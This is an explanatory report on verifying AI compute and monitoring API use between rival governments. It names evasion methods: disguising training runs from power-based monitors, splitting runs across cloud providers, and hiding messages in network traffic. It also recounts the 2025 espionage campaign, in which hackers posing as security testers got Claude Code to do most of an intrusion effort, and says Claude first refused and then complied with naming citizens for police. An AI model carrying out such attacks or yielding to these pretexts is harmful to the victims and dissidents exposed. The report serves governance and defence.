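Power readings are much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could build a classifier to recognise each type of job. The provider would first list the clusters it rents out that are large enough to train a leading model, which removes nearly all its customers from consideration. It would then run known jobs on those clusters, record the patterns and use them to write rules or train a program. Customers would declare what they were doing, the classifier would check the declaration, and staff would investigate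 doubtful cases.

Researchers have worked on the recognition step for several years. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang and Chen (2022) released labelled records of jobs on a university computing system. Programs trained on this data later distinguished ten designs of AI model with 95% accuracy. A group of experiments in 2026 took up a problem that this earlier work did not address, which was finding customers with something to hide.

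Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected the most varied data in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU: 867 training jobs, 352 inference jobs and 185 others, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Almost half of the training jobs were disguised as something else. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier, a random forest that takes a vote among 400 decision trees, was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other jobs as training. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises when these were not in its training data.

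In that experiment, the observer gets the readings through software on the machine. A cloud company can trust such readings when monitoring a customer who controls only part of that software, but a government monitoring a foreign cloud company can't, because the company could falsify them.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the program updated the model's parameters. They also tested four ways of disguising training jobs, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. An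 improved classifier detected at least 98% of the disguised jobs.

Both classifiers need examples of training to learn from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a program only what permitted work looks like, so that it would raise an alarm at anything else. Using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator contaminates the recordings the program learns from, it can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. An inspector from a rival country would therefore have to supervise those recordings inside the data center.

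Most governments would not tolerate a probe on every chip, but a single meter on the building's power supply would be easier to accept. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether such a meter would be enough. The program it describes tracks the once-a-second rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down. With only two meter readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. With the most effective disguise, 13% of runs went undetected through a full day of monitoring, but in a small training experiment that disguise nearly doubled the computing power needed to reach the same result. The power data were simulated, however, and any other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

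None of these experiments used a frontier-scale job. The largest real machine had eight GPUs, and the only building-scale test was simulated. A huge run might be easier to recognise because so many chips work in step, but it might also share its power supply with many other jobs, which could make it harder to pick out. Only a test on a working cluster of tens of thousands of accelerators would settle this, and a large cloud company could run one on its customers' ordinary jobs.

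False alarms are a bigger problem than the accuracy figures suggest. A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute period means about three false alarms a day at each building. Kimpson and his co-authors reduced this to roughly one in a thousand days by combining a whole day's readings. The program for single chips produces one false alarm every 8.8 hours, so running it separately on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. A cloud company can clear up a mistake by calling the customer, but a government that receives a false report about its rival may not believe the correction.

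### One training run, four providers

Suppose the developer in the example rents 25,000 accelerators from each of four providers instead of 100,000 from one. After 29 days, each provider has supplied 2.5 × 10^25 operations. If providers must report any customer above 10^26 operations, none of them would report the developer, although its training run is the size the rule was meant to catch.

A lower threshold would help. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. The threshold applies to the model's total training, however many cloud providers the developer uses. If each cloud company reported customers at the same threshold, all four would report this customer. The developer would need at least ten providers to avoid being reported.

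A lower threshold covers more customers. At the speeds assumed here, 10,000 accelerators pass 10^25 operations in 29 days, and many customers who rent that number are only serving a finished model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a system that requires companies to report large clusters as well as large models, which closes part of the gap. The strictest proposal it discusses sets the cluster limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s. A limit that low would cover university laboratories and small companies, and few governments could process the reports.

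Splitting a training run across cloud providers used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange corrections constantly. Newer methods need much less communication, which also makes the traffic between providers less conspicuous. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about catching split runs, but Rahman and Tajdari point out that Seferis and Fist's argument depends on each provider recognising its own share as training.

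A developer can also move a partly trained model from one provider to the next. No provider then sees the total computing power used, but each sees an unusually high rate of use for a week or so. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate a customer's rate of use as well as the total.

Pooling records is the most direct solution. If all four providers report to one office, and the office can tell that they share a customer, it can add the four amounts of 2.5 × 10^25 to get 10^26. A single country could require this reporting by law.

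Now suppose that two of the providers are under US jurisdiction and two are under Chinese jurisdiction. Each government can find only 5 × 10^25 operations in its own providers' records, half the threshold, so neither has a reason to look further. The developer's own government could ask the developer about the rest, but it may be happy for its rival not to know. As with identity checks, pooling records between the two governments would work best for a customer that neither wants to protect, such as a company in a third country that rents from both sides.

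### The smallest useful record

No two rival governments exchange records of this kind, so the following draft is only an illustration. Each government would add up the figures from its own providers and prepare a record for any customer that had used more than 10^25 operations in a month. In the example, both would prepare the same record:

| Field | Entry | What it would disclose |
|---|---|---|
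| Matching code | A code that is the same on both sides if the customer has the same ultimate owner | That the customer rents from both countries' providers, and possibly its name |
| Month | March 2027 | When a project began and how long it has lasted |
| Operations | 5 × 10^25, rounded to the nearest 5 × 10^24 | The size of the project, and so roughly how ambitious the developer is |
| Type of work | Training (the alternatives are inference, mixed and unknown) | Whether a new model is on its way |
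| Basis of the estimate | Bills and chip counters | How closely the providers can monitor their customers |

The matching code is the most sensitive field. Only a few dozen companies in the world could appear in these records, so either government could run every likely name through the same procedure and identify the customer behind a code. Private set intersection, the cryptographic method that competing providers could use to compare customer lists, would be safer, provided that neither side filled its list with guesses. The governments would then exchange the other fields only for customers on both lists. A training run that passed 10^26 operations on one side alone would need a separate notice, without a code.

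The draft leaves out the customer's name, the model's name, the location of the data center and the type and number of chips. Locations would help spies and saboteurs. Washington could use the number and type of chips to judge how well its export controls were working, so Beijing has a good reason to refuse to disclose them. But without the chip details and the hours they ran, the recipient can't recalculate the total computation and has to take it on trust.

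The exchange would be uneven. A monthly total of 10^25 operations corresponds to about 10,000 H100s in continuous use. By Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership, the five largest American owners could generate at most about 1,400 such records a month, and all Chinese companies together about 100. If most of the American records concerned inference, and providers mislabelled 3% of them as training, Beijing could receive around 40 false reports of American training runs every month. Washington would receive fewer records, but they would be more valuable because it has no other official figures on how Chinese companies use the chips they own.

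Heim and colleagues suggest another arrangement for American allies, in which an American provider reports a foreign customer to that customer's own government, perhaps in return for some information. If the United States extended this to China, Microsoft or Oracle would tell Beijing what Chinese companies were doing abroad. Beijing might welcome that, but Washington would gain only if Beijing shared information in return.

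As a more realistic first step, each government could publish an annual count of training runs above 10^26 operations on its territory. This would not catch a split run, but it would disclose very little, and other countries could compare the count with the models that companies had released. The two governments would also have to agree on how to count operations before they tried anything more ambitious.

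### Projects that the records would miss

Cloud records are most trustworthy when the provider and the developer are different companies. Google is both a provider and a developer, as are several of its largest competitors. A company that trains a model on its own chips would be reporting on itself, and both parts of the business would benefit from a low figure for the computing power used. Heim and colleagues propose closer outside scrutiny of such companies, protection for employees who report violations, and perhaps a register of chip sales to show how much computing power each company has. In China, the register would miss smuggled chips unless their owners declared them.

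A military data center might have no commercial provider, and neither government is likely to include such sites in an exchange of cloud records. The other side would have a fair chance of noticing a large one, since 100,000 H100 chips can draw 70 megawatts (700 watts each), excluding cooling. But it could not tell from outside what the chips were calculating. Each government could therefore move its most sensitive project to a military site, and the agreement would bind only companies.

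More efficient training would weaken the threshold more slowly. If better methods halved the necessary operations every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. The two governments would therefore do better to put the threshold in an annex that officials can revise every year than in the treaty text, although each reduction would bring more customers into the system.

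Developers now improve models in ways that look less like training, which is the most awkward change for monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take more operations than the adjustments. If a project used 10^26 operations, 70% of them for attempts, a provider that counted only what looked like training would record 3 × 10^25. A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it calculate for longer on each question, which involves no training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference, and that nobody has yet worked out a full system for governing computing power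 used for inference.

Providers could respond by counting all of a customer's operations, which compute accounting makes possible. The count would include reinforcement learning. But running a popular chatbot can also take 10^26 operations, and the total would not distinguish it from a project to build a more dangerous model. To tell the two apart, someone would have to know what people were asking the model to do.

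## Monitoring how models are used through APIs

A company that runs a model's API can see what people ask the model to do and how it responds, because requests and answers pass through the company's machines as readable text, images or code. The company also knows which account sent each request, when, from which internet address and how the customer paid. If the model is working as an agent, carrying out a long task with software tools, the record can include the commands the model issued and the documents it worked on.

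A company that rents out chips normally can't see how a customer's model is being used, so it can't tell whether the use is harmless or criminal.

API monitoring is detailed but narrow, because each developer sees only how its own models are used. If one developer refuses or blocks a customer, the customer can move to another. Some customers also reach a model through a cloud company that hosts it, or through an aggregator, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. The developer may then read a request without knowing who wrote it.

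### From sign-up to suspension

The first step in monitoring API use is checking who holds the account. The American developer Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Its systems can require proof of identity when an account seems to be reselling access or operating from an unsupported country, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and the company bans accounts that fail the check. This check is much less strict than the one Egan and Heim proposed for large cloud customers, and people evade it with false names and stolen credit cards.

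Automated classifiers look for signs of misuse in requests, and Anthropic blocks those it is confident are misuse. But a harmful project can consist of harmless-looking requests. When an Iranian user asked openly for malicious software, Claude refused nine times out of ten. It refused less consistently when the user divided the work into small, ordinary programming tasks.

A developer therefore has to look for patterns across many requests and accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anybody might send that once, but if hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, somebody is probably collecting training data. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommend watching for other signs, such as new accounts that immediately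 use their full allowance (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

Human investigators take over when a pattern looks serious. They compare internet addresses, payment methods and timing to find out which accounts are linked, and may ask other companies whether they have seen the same users.

The developer must then choose when to suspend the accounts. Banning each one immediately warns the people behind them, who open new accounts, but waiting until the whole group has been found lets the misuse continue. Finally, the developer decides whom to tell, such as the victims, other developers, cloud companies or the authorities.

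### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers it calls GTG-1002, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers had set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into computer networks. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from scanning a system to attacking it.

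The hackers persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic's systems eventually detected the sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. Monitoring cut the campaign short, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

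Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report does not give the evidence for this or the number of accounts involved, so neither the Chinese government nor anyone else can test the claim. If the attribution is right, a warning to the Chinese government would have alerted the hackers' sponsor.

### The dispute over distillation

The larger quarrel is about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor does it to their models without permission. OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek on 12 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using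 about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and its counts were much larger. The table omits SenseTime, which according to Anthropic bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude, because Anthropic gave no count for it:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Accounts mentioned in September |
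|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 5,380 in one ten-day episode |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | None given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day episode |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | More than 1,500 |
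| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None given | – | None given |

These are counts of what Anthropic detected and attributed, and they can change. In a June letter to senators, the company had put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges from over 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026). The two figures cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. They are compatible because Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and six weeks near that rate would account for the difference.

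The most valuable material was Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before its final answer. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude include it. Anthropic says it now supplies only a summary of the reasoning, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the full version.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot also forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which is less than a busy office worker sends. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 a day at the peak, which is much easier to notice. A developer that looked only for heavy users would have caught Alibaba and missed Moonshot, so developers also need to find out which accounts are connected.

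Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, technical details of the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

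This is more specific than the evidence for GTG-1002, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records. It also has a commercial interest in the accusations and uses them to argue for export controls. The three US agencies repeated the charge on 8 September, naming six Chinese companies and adding that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. Their advisory contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train two of its own, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

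China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of trying to protect a monopoly. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but also offered to discuss AI risks. It objected that American security agencies were intervening on behalf of private businesses, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP's questions, according to its article *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

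The charge of double standards has some merit. American developers face accusations of training on other people's work without permission, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. But Anthropic calls distillation legitimate in general. It objects to fake accounts, stolen cards and evasion of its ban on Chinese customers, and the ministry's statement, as Xinhua reports it, does not address any of these.

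Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. Its own experiments suggest that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. Independent researchers would need to confirm this, but if it is true, a classifier that blocks only questions about weapons will not stop those abilities from spreading.

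### Shutting out foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for everybody.

An API account usually comes with a payment method and an internet address, but neither proves the user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need controls to check nationality.

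Accounts of the government's motive differ. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Geo News' *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* (2026). The News International instead cites concern about military use in China and notes that the order came two days after Anthropic's letter about Alibaba. The timing alone does not show that the two are connected. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

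A nationality rule is a poor defence against distillation because the companies Anthropic accuses were already using false identities, so the rule mainly excludes foreigners who are truthful about their nationality. The episode also gave other governments a reason not to depend on an American API for anything important, including safety work, because Washington can suddenly cut off their access.

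### One million accounts and 100 criminals

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious users are rare. Suppose a developer has one million accounts, of which 100 belong to malicious users. Its detector flags 95% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the other 999,900. The developer gets 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is malicious.

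More checks help a great deal. The following figures assume that the developer re-examines every flagged account twice, and that each new check is as accurate as the first:

| | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Share of flagged accounts that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| After the first check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second | 90 | 100 | 47% |
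| After the third | 86 | 1 | 99% |

The real results would be worse, because the checks would tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a classifier and a hurried investigator could both wrongly flag a security researcher because they study malicious software.

A developer can tolerate many false alarms if it only investigates further, but they matter more if it acts on the first result. The US agencies recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers that are less useful for training. In this example, if a developer did so after one check, 9,999 innocent customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

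Passing names to a rival government is even more dangerous. Suppose an American developer sent the Chinese government every name on the first list, and 1,000 of its million users were Chinese dissidents living abroad. At the average false-alarm rate, the list would include about ten of them. The number could be higher, since people who organise protests and evade censorship write about things that a detector might flag. Unlike a mistaken account ban, the disclosure couldn't be reversed.

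### Patterns, names or conversations

Developers could share three kinds of information from API monitoring, and the risks differ enormously:

| Shared information | Example | Use to the recipient | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat patterns | Hackers pose as security testers and split attacks into small tasks | Search its own records for the same method | Attackers learn which signs to avoid |
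| Account identifiers | Names, email addresses, internet addresses, payment details | Find and ban, or arrest, the same people | Exposure of innocent users and dissidents |
| Content | Requests, answers and uploaded files | Judge whether the accusation is justified | Exposure of private data, business secrets and instructions for attacks |

Companies already share information about attacks widely. Anthropic publishes descriptions of the attacks it finds, which Chinese developers and officials can read. It also shares technical indicators privately with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. American and Chinese developers have no comparable private exchange with each other, and their governments have not agreed to one.

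The most serious objection to sharing names or conversations with China is that the government could use them to monitor dissidents. Anthropic banned accounts that it linked to Chinese police and state security offices, which were using Claude to monitor critics of the government. One user asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Claude at first refused another user's request to name ten private citizens for the authorities to control, but then complied. If an American company reported suspicious users to Beijing, the information could reach the same kinds of offices.

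Limiting sharing to crimes that both governments recognise, such as terrorism, would not settle who counts as a terrorist. For example, reports that one of these offices produced with Claude described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. Sharing only threat patterns would be better, because the recipient would have to find suspects in its own records and would learn nothing about the other country's users.

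The monitoring itself raises a privacy objection, because it requires a company to scan its customers' conversations. It can limit the intrusion by letting staff read only what software has flagged, which in the earlier example would mean about 1% of accounts. That protects most users from curious employees, but it is less reassuring to a foreign government. Anthropic's report described some requests, forwarded by Moonshot and DeepSeek, that contained official secrets. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Another request exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. These users thought they were dealing with a Chinese company. Beijing could reasonably conclude that an American developer's safety monitoring also gives it access to Chinese intelligence.

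Commercial secrecy is easier to protect. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and also found Alibaba using Claude for research on model design. API records can therefore reveal a competitor's plans, so no company will want to hand its customers' records to a rival. A description of an attack method, published some months later without customer names, reveals much less. But the developer should keep the details of its detection system secret. One laboratory tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

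### Models that nobody can watch

API monitoring doesn't work for an open-weight model running on the user's own hardware, because the developer receives no requests. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Anthropic encountered this limit when it banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban ended Claude's help with the engineering, but it did not affect the finished system, which ran on local computers with a local model.

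How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Many of China's leading models are open-weight, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep theirs closed. A Tom's Hardware journalist judged that DeepSeek's 2025 model and Moonshot's Kimi K3 of 2026 were not quite as capable as the best American models but came close at far lower cost. The journalist did not estimate the lag in months. If the assessment is roughly right, API monitoring covers a dangerous new ability only for the short time before an open-weight model acquires it. Distillation may shorten that time further. The US agencies claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Fable 5.

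Some use of open-weight models can still be monitored. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can monitor requests just as the original developer would. The United States and China could each require hosts on their own territory to do this, and exchange only threat patterns. Criminal groups with enough chips of their own would still avoid monitoring, as would either government's intelligence services.

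## Proving claims without handing over secrets

A government has little reason to trust cloud records and API logs from a rival's companies. It would want evidence it could check for itself, but would refuse to show the rival its own models, training data or data center defences.

Two long studies from July 2025 looked for ways to verify claims without exposing secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divided verification into checking that declared work is genuine and within the rules, checking that known data centers do no undeclared work, and looking for hidden data centers. They outlined six largely independent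 sources of evidence: features built into chips, taps on network cables, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying. They expect a determined state could get around the technical ones until research advances considerably.

Companies, research groups and friendly governments have tested some of the technical methods, but rival governments have not used any of them on each other's AI.

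### Protected processing and signed statements

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that hides code and data from whoever operates the machine. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement about what code it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two work together.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the protected environment starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the environment holds in memory, so an operator who reads the memory sees only scrambled data.

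As each layer of software loads, the machine computes the layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the program. The chip signs the list of hashes and sends it to the outside party. That party compares the list with the hashes of a program it has already inspected. It also checks that the reply includes a random number it has just sent, so that the operator cannot reuse an old reply. It sends its data only if both checks succeed. The comparison is useful only if outsiders can rebuild the program from its source code and get the same hash. Otherwise they would know that the software had not changed, but not what it did.

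An attestation can prove that a particular model was given a particular test, or that a training program used a particular dataset, but it cannot show what unprotected machines at the same site are doing.

The outside party also has to trust the chip's manufacturer because, as Trask and colleagues point out, a cloud company could break the protection if the manufacturer colluded with it. Two companies can reasonably consider such collusion unlikely. But the leading chips with this protection come from American companies, and China might expect Washington to pressure them into colluding. Washington would have the same worry about attestations signed by Huawei.

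Physical access is another weakness. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), researchers disclosed two attacks in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker inserts a small device between a computer's memory and its socket. The attacks work because the computer always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, and fixing this would require new processors. Guards at a commercial data center make such tampering difficult, but in an inspection between rivals the guards may work for the side with a reason to cheat. Software designers often leave physical attacks out of their designs. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting to the properties of large models, explicitly excludes them and assumes that Nvidia's hardware is sound.

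*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 chip encrypts neither its own high-speed memory nor the direct links between GPUs. The later Blackwell chips encrypt those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that industry designed these features for commercial customers, not to withstand the United States or China. He considers them good enough for ordinary commercial models but not for state secrets.

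### Tests in which neither side sees the other's material

Companies have taken safety testing further than any other use of these methods. A tester wants to keep its questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass. The developer also wants to keep the model's parameters secret, because anyone who has them can run the model themselves.

The first trial, in 2024, involved the nonprofit OpenMined and staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes running GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset inside a protected H100. The model and dataset stood in for the secret model and test. The process took 28 minutes; the machines needed only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

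In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets, in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI safety institute each evaluated a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with unpublished questions. The Singaporean questions were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

Each side first received a dummy version of the other's material so it could write compatible code. Both checked the attestation before sending the real model and questions into a protected machine. Because some of the code was secret, software confirmed that the hidden passages used only approved functions, none of which could send data out. The machine ran the test, sent the evaluator the results and shut down. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*,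 Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, and the testers did not see the model's parameters.

This is a considerable advance on the 2024 trial, but the test ran in Google's own cloud. Google was both the developer and the machine's operator, so the testers' secrecy depended on the chip makers and on Google not attacking its own hardware. China would not accept that arrangement, though Singapore might.

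The method also works on much larger models. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain examined GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected H200s. The think tank's tools recorded the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Protection slowed this work by about a third, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use, mainly because the tools made the processor send many more separate instructions to the GPUs over an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company supplied the platform. GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, so the trial did not test whether a Chinese developer would trust American chips with a secret model.

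### China's questions about the H20

China has already raised concerns that an American chip might contain "backdoors", or secret ways for outsiders to get in. Nvidia designed the chip, the H20, for the Chinese market, with reduced performance to comply with US export controls. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the possible backdoors. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and American experts who claimed that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and switch them off remotely.

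Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let somebody access or control them, and the Chinese regulator had published no technical evidence for its suspicions. A few days after the denial, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that no chip should have a secret kill switch, because hackers would eventually find it.

The timing suggests that commercial and political motives played a part, since China was also trying to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. But the fear was reasonable, because Nvidia could not prove its denial. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites an Oxford survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture that found no single technique good enough against a highly capable adversary. For example, a factory could swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package,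 and no software update could fix this.

The dispute complicates verification because the features that worried Beijing resemble the ones that would help an inspector. A chip that reports its location or software to a foreign government can provide useful evidence, but the reporting is espionage unless both sides have agreed to it. Adding such features to exported chips without China's consent would make that consent harder to obtain later. Verification methods that work outside the chip avoid much of this dispute.

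### Running part of the work again

An inspector can check a declared computation by repeating some of it. While the data center runs, its operator computes a hash of each batch of inputs and outputs and gives the hashes to the inspector. The inspector cannot read the data from the hashes, but if the operator later changes a record, it will no longer match its hash.

The inspector then chooses records at random. The operator sends the originals to a separate checking cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, runs the calculation again and compares the answers. For training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, and the checking cluster repeats the steps between one copy and the next. The inspector learns only whether the results agree.

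The sample can be small. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the data center produced a million records or a trillion. If one in ten thousand is false, the chance falls to 27%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to expose a large deception than a small one. It cannot find work that the operator never declared, because it leaves no record to sample.

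Results can also differ even when no one cheats, because computers round numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These small differences may eventually change a word in the model's answer. Cankaya and colleagues cite evidence that using the same hardware, software and grouping of requests can produce identical results, and that DeepSeek has published software that does this for a leading model. To check work done on Huawei chips, the checking cluster would probably need Huawei chips too, or a program that imitates their rounding exactly.

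The checking cluster handles the actual model and, if the data center serves customers, their conversations, so it needs better protection than almost any other computer in the agreement. A cryptographic proof could reduce this exposure. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the operator commits to the intermediate values of a calculation and the inspector checks a few randomly chosen paths through it. This is much faster than proving the entire calculation, but the checked paths reveal some of the values. The paper suggests a further layer of cryptography to hide them.

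Engineers have begun to build re-running systems. The British hardware firm Amodo is working on a pilot with a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing operates a test site with H100s where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

### Taps and meters outside the chips

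External sensors offer a way to look for undeclared work without relying on the chip's manufacturer. Power meters can often be used to identify training from its pattern of power use, as the experiments with workload classifiers found, but they give poor counts of operations when the operator is trying to cheat. Network taps provide evidence from data traffic, since a data center has to transmit its results.

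Cankaya and colleagues designed a device through which all traffic between an AI data center and the outside world would pass. An operator could hide messages in the unused parts of data packets or in their timing, so the device overwrites the unused parts and releases packets on a fixed schedule. It then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector.

The two sides do not need to trust the same processor. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can check that it contains only hashes. Another splitter lets the inspector check that the operator has not altered the hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side secretly commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them, so neither side can control the result.

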